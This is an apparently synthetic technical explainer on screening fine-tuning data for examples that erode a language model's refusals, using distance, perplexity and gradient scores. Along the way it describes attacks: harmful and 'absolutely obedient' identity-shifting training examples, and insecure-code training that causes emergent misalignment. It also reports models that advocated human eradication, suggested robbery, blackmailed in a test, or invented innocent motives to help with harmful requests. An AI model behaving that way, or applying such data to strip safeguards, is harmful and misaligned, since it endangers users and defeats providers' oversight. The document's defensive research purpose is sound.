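# Distance-based detection of fine-tuning data that erodes a model's safety behaviour

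## Fine-tuning, safety behaviour and the detection task

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one task or style of answer. A hospital might fine-tune a general chat model on a few thousand medical questions with good answers. Since 2023 researchers have known that fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when nothing in the new data looks harmful. Safety erosion is a measured rise in harmful or compliant answers to harmful requests after fine-tuning. Safety-eroding data are the training examples that cause it, whether or not they look harmful.

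Distance-based detection is meant to find fine-tuning examples that would erode a model's safety behaviour before anyone trains on them. Someone collects a reference set of examples, measures how far each new example lies from it, and treats the distance as a warning. Two common measures, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, both yield an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which indicates how much an example differs from the reference set.

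A fine-tuning example is typically a short conversation: a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a user's message, and the answer that the model should learn to give. Training changes the model's parameters, the very many numbers that determine its output, so that those answers become more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training looks for the change Δθ to the existing parameters θ that minimises

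−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system prompt, user message and target answer of example i. Nothing in this expression refers to safety. A change that makes the target answers likelier and also makes refusals rarer does just as well, by this measure, as one that leaves refusals alone.

Much fine-tuning is offered as a service, in which a customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the model. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that the customer then controls only the data, while the provider controls everything else and may filter the uploaded data. Providers do not usually repeat their safety training after each job, because it is expensive and may damage the fine-tuning the customer paid for. Checking the data before training is therefore an attractive safeguard.

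### How a model learns to refuse, and how researchers measure it

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's procedure. In a supervised stage, the model learns to imitate good answers to safety-related prompts. In a reinforcement-learning stage, it writes its own answers and a separate model scores them. Under the older scheme, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused, which made its behaviour sensitive to the wording of the request. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same details in a more suspicious tone. For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer scores zero, while a cautious,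 general answer can still receive a positive score.

Models can learn to refuse harmful requests from little data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the training set, substantially improved the safety of an early LLaMA model. With too many demonstrations, models began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that this happens because models associate stock refusal phrases with surface cues in harmful prompts as well as with their meaning. If refusal depends partly on such superficial associations, it is less surprising that later training can disrupt them.

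To measure refusal, researchers send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and calculate the share that it answers harmfully. This share is called the attack success rate, a term from security research that is used even when nobody is attacking the model. A widely used list is HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built from the uses prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's policies. It has 330 requests, thirty in each of eleven categories. GPT-4 uses the policy, the request and a rubric to score each of the model's answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The average is the harmfulness score. The share of answers that get a 5 is the harmfulness rate, which is one version of the attack success rate.

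A cruder version of the attack success rate counts every answer that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a success. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, computed both versions for a Llama-2 model after training on 100 openly harmful examples. The phrase count gave 95.3% and a GPT-3.5 judge gave 65.8%, so attack success rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

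Single measurements of harmfulness are also not very reliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated identical fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, and in the worst case the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and that the automatic judge marked many of these answers unsafe. For one Qwen model, measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% after such training, and at least part of that rise came from incoherent answers. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested the measures of harmfulness, and the best scored only 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety erosion is therefore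 a noisy quantity to predict, and a difference of a few points after one training run is weak evidence that a detector works.

### The finding of 2023

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose parameters Meta had released. They used a series of datasets, each less obviously harmful than the last. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the data.

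| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

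Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five parameter updates on Llama-2. The identity-shifting examples contain no toxic language. They train the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers to innocent requests with a phrase of eager agreement. Alpaca and Dolly are general collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection for questions about images. These ordinary datasets did much less damage, but the damage was unintended, and higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse.

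The paper offered two possible causes: the model forgets its safety training as it learns other things, or training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. Fraser and colleagues later kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had a small Llama model write the answers, then trained that same model on them. Harmfulness rose far less than it did with the original answers. The fine-tuning process alone is therefore not enough to explain the erosion. Something about answers that are new to the model seems to matter, which is encouraging for attempts to detect the problem by measuring distance.

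Erosion from ordinary data is common but not universal. Fraser and colleagues saw it in every combination of open model and original dataset they tried. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell back, and the Qwen model's harmfulness fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics. The results may differ partly because the two groups used different measures. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted answers that a safety classifier labelled harmful. For the smallest model in the later study, these two measures often moved in opposite directions.

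### Three kinds of safety-eroding data

An openly harmful training example pairs a harmful request with an answer that fulfils it, so any reader can see what is wrong with it.

Narrowly flawed data contain a fault confined to one field. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The requests did not ask for insecure code, and the answers did not mention it. The model went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication. This broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow flaw is called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI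 reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also produced it with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when screening data by eye, did slightly more damage than glaringly wrong advice.

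Emergent misalignment involves more than a loss of refusal. Wang and colleagues produced it just as readily in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it appears in answers to innocent questions. Domingues and colleagues therefore treat it as a separate failure, which must appear outside the field of the training data and not result from lost capability. An attack success rate on harmful requests can miss much of it. A detector that predicts weakened refusal well may not predict emergent misalignment, so it needs to be tested on each separately.

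Benign-looking data, such as Alpaca, Dolly and some mathematics and programming datasets, have no fault that a reader could point to. *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which several open reasoning models, after harmless training in mathematics and programming, justified helping with harmful requests by inventing innocent motives for the user. Some examples in benign-looking datasets appear to do more damage than others, since He and colleagues picked out 100 Alpaca examples that eroded refusals far more than a random 100 did.

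The identity-shifting examples do not fit this scheme well. Their narrow flaw is a habit of obedience, but someone unaware of the attack could mistake several of them for harmless role-play.

### Why content filters are not enough

Standard content filters, which check what a text says, performed poorly in 2023 even on openly harmful pairs, though Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, regard such pairs as easy to screen out with standard tools. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's moderation service, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and two other tools flagged at most 27% of either. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, so a capable model with a clear policy can screen out openly harmful examples. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the other tools flagged the identity-shifting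 examples.

Making toxicity filters more accurate would not solve the problem of benign-looking data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* that these filters are designed to flag clearly harmful content, which a benign example that weakens refusals does not contain. Narrowly flawed data fall between clearly harmful and benign-looking data. A security scanner might well catch vulnerable code, but someone must first think to look for vulnerabilities, and the scanner cannot detect bad advice about brakes.

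Even a filter for one specific trait can fail to remove it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies traits that Google's Gemini acquires in supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. Deleting certain small sets of prompts from the training data left the behaviour in place, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts removed it. A behaviour may therefore come from a property of answers throughout the dataset rather than from a few bad rows.

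### The task

A detector is given a safety-trained model M, a reference set R and a candidate dataset D. Before any training on D, it must assign a score s(z) to each example z in D, or a single score S(D) to the whole dataset. Higher scores should correspond to more safety erosion when someone fine-tunes M on that data. A provider can use the example scores to delete rows, and the dataset score to decide whether to accept or reject an upload, or whether to test the resulting model more carefully.

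A large distance from R is a warning sign when R holds ordinary, safe examples, but a small distance is the warning sign when R holds harmful ones. Li and colleagues use both kinds of set. One pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other pairs the same requests with refusals. Their score compares an example's similarity to each set.

The quantity to predict is also less well defined than s(z) suggests. Researchers learn little from fine-tuning a model on one example, so they train on groups. The erosion they measure depends on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the rest of the data, as well as on the examples themselves.

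A distance-based method must first turn text into numbers. Activations are the numbers M computes internally as it reads a text. He and colleagues, for example, use those of the final layer at the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer. Outside embeddings are vectors produced by a separate model, typically so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and they carry no information about M. A gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that training on an example would call for. Gradient-based scores are the main alternative to plain distance, and much of the available evidence concerns them.

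Three figures describe how well a score picks out target examples. AUROC is the chance that a random target example scores above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. Recall is the share of target examples that the detector flags at a given threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary examples that it wrongly flags. When targets are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged examples are harmless. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 examples are safety-eroding, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 900 of them along with 4,950 harmless ones.

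### Unusual is not the same as damaging

An OOD score measures how unusual a dataset is, but the task is to predict whether training on it will damage the model's safety behaviour. Alpaca is very ordinary instruction data, yet fine-tuning on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. A dataset in a rare dialect or on an obscure trade would probably lie far from most reference sets, but that alone gives no reason to expect more harm from it than from Alpaca.

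Fine-tuning on insecure code caused broad misbehaviour, but most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues paired the same code with a request that presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) observes that the two datasets are nearly identical token for token. A distance that responds mainly to wording or topic would therefore give them similar scores, even though only one does serious damage.

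It is only partly known whether another measurement can separate such close neighbours. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matched secure code examples by how closely each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of harmful answers. The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Both models had already undergone the insecure-code training, and the harmful answers were their own, so nobody could have computed these particular scores before the training damaged the models.

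## How the distance scores are computed

A distance score needs one vector (a list of numbers) for each fine-tuning example. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector for every token. A 500-token conversation in a 32-layer model therefore yields 16,000 vectors, each with perhaps a few thousand numbers. The detector's builder picks a layer and pools its token vectors, which means combining them into one, usually by averaging. An outside embedding model returns a single vector per text, so the builder doesn't have to choose a layer or a pooling method.

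Most of the formulas come from work on detecting images unlike anything in an image classifier's training data. They apply to text with few changes.

### Mahalanobis distance

Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the reference set is the four points (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5). Their mean is (0, 0). The first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. Their covariance is zero, meaning they do not rise and fall together.

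Two new points, (3, 0) and (0, 1.5), lie 3 and 1.5 from the mean in a straight line (Euclidean distance), so the first looks more unusual. But the reference points often lie 2 units from the mean horizontally and never more than 0.5 vertically. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each deviation by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) in that direction. The first point then scores 3/2 = 1.5 and the second 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the second is more unusual by this measure.

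When coordinates are correlated, the general formula is

MD(z)² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the new vector, μ is the reference mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of every coordinate's variance and every pair's covariance. Many papers skip the square root, which does not change the ranking.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to neural networks. They computed one mean for each class of image and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed. For one network trained on everyday objects, the method caught 90.9% of images from a collection of scenes, while the best earlier method caught 45.6%.

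Lee and colleagues got their best results by combining scores from several layers. In one test, the last layer's score alone detected 54.5% of foreign images, while the combined score detected 91.5%. But they chose how much weight to give each layer using sample foreign images, or deliberately distorted images as a substitute, and someone screening fine-tuning data may have no comparable examples. Later work mostly uses a single late layer.

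Fine-tuning data also rarely come with class labels. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, worked without labels by fitting one mean and covariance matrix to the input texts and another pair to the output texts. A detector for fine-tuning data can likewise score either the request or the answer. The choice matters for the insecure-code data because an outside embedding of the code alone would be the same whether or not the request mentioned a security course.

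*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter for software built on language models. The filter averages each input's token vectors from the second-to-last layer and uses labels to compute one mean for safe inputs and one for unsafe inputs. An input's score is its distance to the nearer mean, so an input that closely resembles known unsafe ones gets a low score.

Once the detector has μ and Σ, it no longer needs the reference texts. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 16.8 million entries, however large the reference set is.

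### When the covariance matrix misbehaves

The formula needs the inverse of Σ, and this causes most of the practical trouble. It helps to rewrite the squared distance as a sum over independent directions:

MD(z)² = Σⱼ lⱼ² / λⱼ

The squared distance is Σⱼ lⱼ²/λⱼ, where Σⱼ means "add up over j", lⱼ is the deviation along direction j, and λⱼ is the reference set's variance in that direction. Where λⱼ is close to zero, even a small deviation produces a large score. Suppose the worked example had a third coordinate with a variance of 0.0001. A deviation of 0.1 along it would by itself give a distance of 10, far more than either of the earlier points.

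The formula fails if λⱼ is exactly zero, which happens whenever the reference set has fewer examples than the vectors have coordinates. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AP-OOD* and could evaluate one Mahalanobis variant only with 1,024 or more auxiliary examples. A few hundred safety demonstrations are far too few for a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, unless the matrix is modified.

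One remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, which is a form of regularisation. With 0.01 added, the troublesome deviation scores about 1 instead of 10, and the scores of the two original points barely change. Another remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over many directions. On image models, this beat both plain Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

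Dropping directions can hide a flaw, because the flaw may show up only in a direction in which the reference set hardly varies. In the worked example, a rule that kept 90% of the variance would discard the second coordinate, and (0, 1.5) would look perfectly typical.

### The Gaussian assumption

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference vectors as a single Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, or as one such cloud per class. Under that assumption, the squared distance is, apart from constants, the negative logarithm of how probable the vector is. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian vectors in classifiers, because a standard classifier assigns probabilities in the same form as a set of Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance. But they concluded only that the vectors "might" be Gaussian.

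Mahalanobis distance assumes that the vectors form Gaussian clouds, but often they do not. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in several image models, vector lengths varied much more than this assumption allows. In one of these models, long vectors scored as foreign and short ones as ordinary, regardless of where the images came from. When the threshold let 95% of ordinary images pass, the detector missed 58.2% of foreign images, compared with 31.3% for a similar model whose vector lengths fit the assumption better. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models. The tests covered only image models, but scaling takes little computation, so it is worth trying on a language model's activations.

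### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Plain Mahalanobis distance works best on data very unlike the reference set. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied why it does worse on closer data. In one pair of image collections, images from outside the reference set stood out in the 120 directions of greatest variance. In all the other directions, they scored about the same as images from the reference set, but there were so many of these directions that their summed scores hid the difference found in the first 120.

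Their remedy subtracts a second distance, measured from a broad background set:

RMD(z) = MD(z)² − MD₀(z)²

In the worked example, suppose background data also have a mean of (0, 0), but a variance of 4 in both coordinates. The point (3, 0) now scores 2.25 − 2.25 = 0, because background data vary just as much in that direction. The point (0, 1.5) scores 9 − 0.56 = 8.44. Only deviations that are unusual for the reference set in particular now raise the score. Under the Gaussian assumption, the subtraction compares how probable the vector is under the reference and background distributions.

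For the image pair, this raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. The gain was larger for user requests outside the scope of a digital assistant, where the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920 with vectors from BERT, an early language model. That advantage disappeared once BERT was fine-tuned on the reference data, when plain Mahalanobis reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. On genetic sequences, the advantage remained after fine-tuning. A provider screening an upload would normally use a chat model that has not been fine-tuned on the reference set, which is closer to the case of BERT before fine-tuning, where the correction helped.

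*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also reports that plain Mahalanobis distance does poorly on images close to the reference set. Adjusting the covariance matrix improved both the plain and relative versions.

The relative version doubles what the detector must store and requires choosing a background set. Ren, Luo and colleagues used general web text as background for a model that summarised BBC news. This raised the AUROC for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles from 0.651 to 0.828, measured on the input articles. In a translation test, the relative version lowered the AUROC on legal text from 0.511 to 0.389, which is worse than guessing. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the reference set than any other test set did, which may be why no method did well on them.

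### Nearest-neighbour distance

The four reference points in the worked example form two clusters, one on the left and one on the right, and their mean lies in the empty space between them. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean, so a point at the mean scores zero, the most typical score possible, even though no reference points lie there.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by measuring from the reference points themselves. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, define it as

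rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

which is the Euclidean distance from z to its k-th closest reference vector. For the worked example, the scores are as follows.

| New point | Euclidean distance from mean | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | Nearest neighbour, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), just outside a cluster | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 5.02 |
| (0, 1.5), above the gap | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
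| (0, 0), in the gap | 0 | 0 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| (2, 0), inside a cluster | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.03 |

With k = 1, the point inside a cluster correctly looks the most typical and the gap looks suspicious. With k = 3, the empty gap again wrongly looks the most typical, because each cluster has only two members and the third neighbour is always in the other cluster. A small group of legitimate but unusual examples in a reference set would be scored wrongly for the same reason if k were larger than the group.

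Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, using values from 50 to 1,000 for different image collections. Detection hardly changed when they kept only 1% of the largest reference set and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone. Scaling the vectors to length 1 mattered much more. Without it, the share of foreign images missed rose by 61 percentage points, because ordinary images had longer vectors and so lay far from one another.

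The method needs no covariance matrix or Gaussian assumption. On the largest image collection, with a conventionally trained model, it missed 54.7% of foreign images, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. However, the detector must store every reference vector. For 100,000 examples with 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 1.6 gigabytes, which is manageable.

The method still assumes that ordinary data are dense and that foreign data fall where reference points are sparse. Sun and colleagues' mathematical justification also assumes that foreign data are spread evenly outside the dense regions. Nothing suggests that safety-eroding data are distributed this way, and the Alpaca dataset is a reason to doubt it.

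### Perplexity

Perplexity does without vectors altogether. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a three-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Dividing by T corrects for length, because each added token usually lowers the text's total probability.

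This score requires no choice of layer, pooling method or k, and only the language model has to be stored. The reference set affects the score only through that model's training. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on the reference set before scoring anything. Without this step, the score measures distance from whatever data the model was originally trained on.

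The same study found that perplexity detected changes of style or domain well. With short film-review excerpts as the reference set, it identified reviews of local businesses with an AUROC of 0.987. It was much weaker when only the topic changed. For news stories in unfamiliar categories from the same outlet, its AUROC was 0.602, against 0.789 for a score based on a classifier's confidence. Perplexity was also misleadingly low for repetitive text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

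Perplexity is the only one of the scores that directly measures the loss that fine-tuning minimises. The logarithm of an answer's perplexity, given the request, is the average loss per token. A high value therefore means that the model has to change a lot to produce that answer. This is consistent with the finding by Fraser and colleagues that answers written by the model itself did much less damage. Self-influence, a gradient score, is closer still to the effect of training but takes more compute.

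### What averaging over tokens loses

Averaging token vectors can erase the difference between ordinary and foreign texts. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which every text has two tokens. In ordinary texts, one token vector lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In foreign texts, they lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token vector from one kind of text is close to any from the other, but both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

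Averaging over tokens can dilute the effect of a short passage. If ten tokens of a 500-token program contain a vulnerability and the rest is normal, the average moves by only a fiftieth of the shift in those ten tokens. Short texts, by contrast, tend to land further from the mean because an average over fewer tokens varies more.

Some detectors do not average over tokens. He and colleagues used the vector of the answer's last token, which also depends on all the earlier tokens. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a study of models that control robots, computes a separate Mahalanobis distance at each token position and keeps the largest. Taking the maximum prevents the other tokens from diluting the effect of a single odd one, though in text it would presumably also react to rare surnames and typing errors.

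AP-OOD, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, learns how to weight tokens. Squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions. For each direction, AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which tokens that point along that direction count for more. It learns the directions from the reference set. A setting called β controls how uneven the weights are, and at β = 0 all tokens count equally. In a test on news summarisation, the mean AUROC was 0.841 with β = 0 and 0.990 with β = 0.25. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that equal weighting loses useful information.

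### Spotting text from another source

Hofmann and colleagues also compared the scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model of the same general type as today's chat models. They used the Pile, the large mixed collection of text Pythia was trained on, as the reference set. The table gives the AUROC for telling each foreign source from the Pile.

| Foreign source | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
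|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Company annual reports | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Articles on long Covid | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clinical notes | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Twitter posts | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The scores were designed for this task, but the two classic distances perform only moderately well on it. The 4Chan result is the most worrying for safety uses. An AUROC of 0.35 means that posts from a forum notorious for abuse usually looked more typical of the Pile than the Pile's own text did. This may be because the Pile includes computer code, scientific papers and much else, which puts plain conversational English near the center of a very broad distribution.

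A method with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at a practical threshold. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary text, Mahalanobis missed 76% of foreign text on average, perplexity missed 59% and AP-OOD missed 56%. On 4Chan, AP-OOD missed 88% despite its AUROC of 0.88.

The results also depend heavily on details of the set-up. Ren, Luo and colleagues, and Hofmann and colleagues, both tried to detect material from CNN and the Daily Mail using a summarisation model called PEGASUS, fine-tuned on the same BBC articles. With plain Mahalanobis distance on the model's outputs, the first group reported an AUROC of 0.944 and the second 0.627. Their AUROCs for perplexity were close, at 0.424 and 0.417, both worse than guessing.

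In translation, the perplexity results diverged. On texts about information technology, Ren, Luo and colleagues got 0.343 and Hofmann and colleagues got 0.913. Each group had trained its own translation model on the same English–French collection. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation better than summarisation because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has summaries. That may be right, but it cannot explain why two models trained for the same task produced opposite results.

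## Theory of distance and the effect of training

Calculus gives an estimate of how a single small training step on an example would change the model's refusals. Comparing that estimate with a distance score shows what the score leaves out.

### The effect of one training step

Let L_S(θ) be the safety loss, for instance the average loss on refusals to a fixed list of harmful requests. It is low when refusals are probable. Write g_S for its gradient and g_z for the gradient of the loss on a training example z. A gradient records how fast a loss rises as each parameter increases, so training moves the parameters the opposite way:

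θ′ = θ − η g_z

where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the safety loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement:

L_S(θ′) − L_S(θ) ≈ g_S · (θ′ − θ) = −η g_S · g_z

The dot denotes an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The error in the approximation shrinks with η². Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this formula to find which training examples influence a given prediction. They call an example a proponent if training on it lowers the loss in question and an opponent if training on it raises that loss, so opponents of the safety loss are the data that erode safety.

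Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety gradient is (1, 0) and η is 0.1.

| Gradient of the example | Squared length | Inner product with (1, 0) | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 5 | −2 | +0.2 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | −0.2 |
| (0, √5) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Three training examples can have gradients at the same distance from the origin even though training on one erodes safety, training on another improves it, and training on the third does neither. Distance alone can't distinguish these cases because it is never negative, so it doesn't indicate the direction of the effect.

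Measuring distance from two reference points restores the sign. Suppose a harmful reference gradient is at (−1, 0) and a safe one is at (1, 0). The squared distance to the safe point minus the squared distance to the harmful point is 8 for (−2, 1), −8 for (2, 1) and 0 for (0, √5). This works in general because the squared terms in g_z cancel, leaving an inner product plus a constant. This is a good reason to compare each example with both harmful and safe data, as Li and colleagues do. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SQSD, a score that similarly compares each example's parameter update with a dangerous direction and a safe one.

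### What activations leave out

Most distance scores use activations, not gradients. The two are related. In a linear layer, the gradient at a single token is the product of the activation v entering the layer and an error signal e, which records how the loss responds to the layer's output. For two examples, the inner product of their gradients is then

(v₁ · v₂)(e₁ · e₂)

Activation similarity supplies only one of the two factors.

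The error signal in the final layer is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. Suppose a model about to answer a harmful request refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. An example that teaches refusal has the error signal (0.9, 0.1) − (1, 0) = (−0.1, 0.1), and one that teaches compliance has (0.9, −0.9). The two examples have identical activations at this point because the model has read the same text, so the distance between them is zero. The inner product of their error signals is −0.18, so training on compliance makes refusal less likely. A vector taken at the end of the answer would differ between the two examples, but the difference would not necessarily correspond to the effect on safety.

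Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a version for whole answers, in which the change in the probability of an acceptable answer depends on a similarity term, the prediction error, and the direction that separates acceptable from unacceptable next tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise separates a term for similarity between examples from one that supplies "energy and direction". Huang, Chen and Dong assume that the pattern of similarities stays fairly stable during training. Their supporting evidence comes from short runs that updated all the parameters of base models, and a long job on a safety-trained chat model may behave differently.

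The formula also contains the factor s(1 − s), where s is the current probability of an acceptable answer. This factor is 0.0099 at s = 0.99 and 0.25 at s = 0.5. Other things being equal, the same example would therefore do about 25 times as much damage to a model that answers acceptably half the time as to one that does so 99% of the time.

### Self-influence

Self-influence is the squared length of an example's gradient:

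Self-Inf(z) = g_z · g_z = ‖g_z‖²

The self-influence of z, multiplied by η, estimates how much one step on z reduces the loss on z. All three examples in the table above have a self-influence of 5.

Self-influence limits the possible damage from a single training step. The size of an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so one step on z changes the safety loss by at most η‖g_S‖‖g_z‖. High self-influence means only that a large effect is possible. An example with very low self-influence cannot do much in one step, although thousands of small changes in the same direction can add up.

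Self-influence is good at finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the training images in a standard dataset and ranked all the images by self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. However, an example that erodes refusals may have a correct answer, so it may not be an outlier in the way that a mislabelled image is by construction.

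In the final layer, self-influence at one token is ‖v‖²‖e‖². In the refusal example, ‖e‖² is 1.62 for compliance and 0.02 for refusal, so the example that teaches compliance scores 81 times as high. This is the desired result, but it occurs because compliance was improbable. A harmless answer in an unfamiliar style would score high for the same reason.

Answer length also matters. If the loss averages over T tokens whose gradients have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the squared length of the average gradient falls as 1/T. That may help explain why over 90% of the examples that Guan and colleagues selected for the highest self-influence had very short answers. Their adjusted score, Self-Inf-N, corrects for this bias. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a related complaint that outliers with very large gradients make inner products overstate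 their influence. Cosine similarity, the inner product divided by both lengths, removes the effect of size and keeps the sign. It is −0.89 for (−2, 1) and 0.89 for (2, 1).

### How well the one-step formula fits fine-tuning

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent that takes small steps on one example at a time. Garima and colleagues checked the small-step approximation on a 240,000-parameter network that classified handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The researchers used low learning rates and large batches to reduce noise, and low learning rates also make the approximation more accurate.

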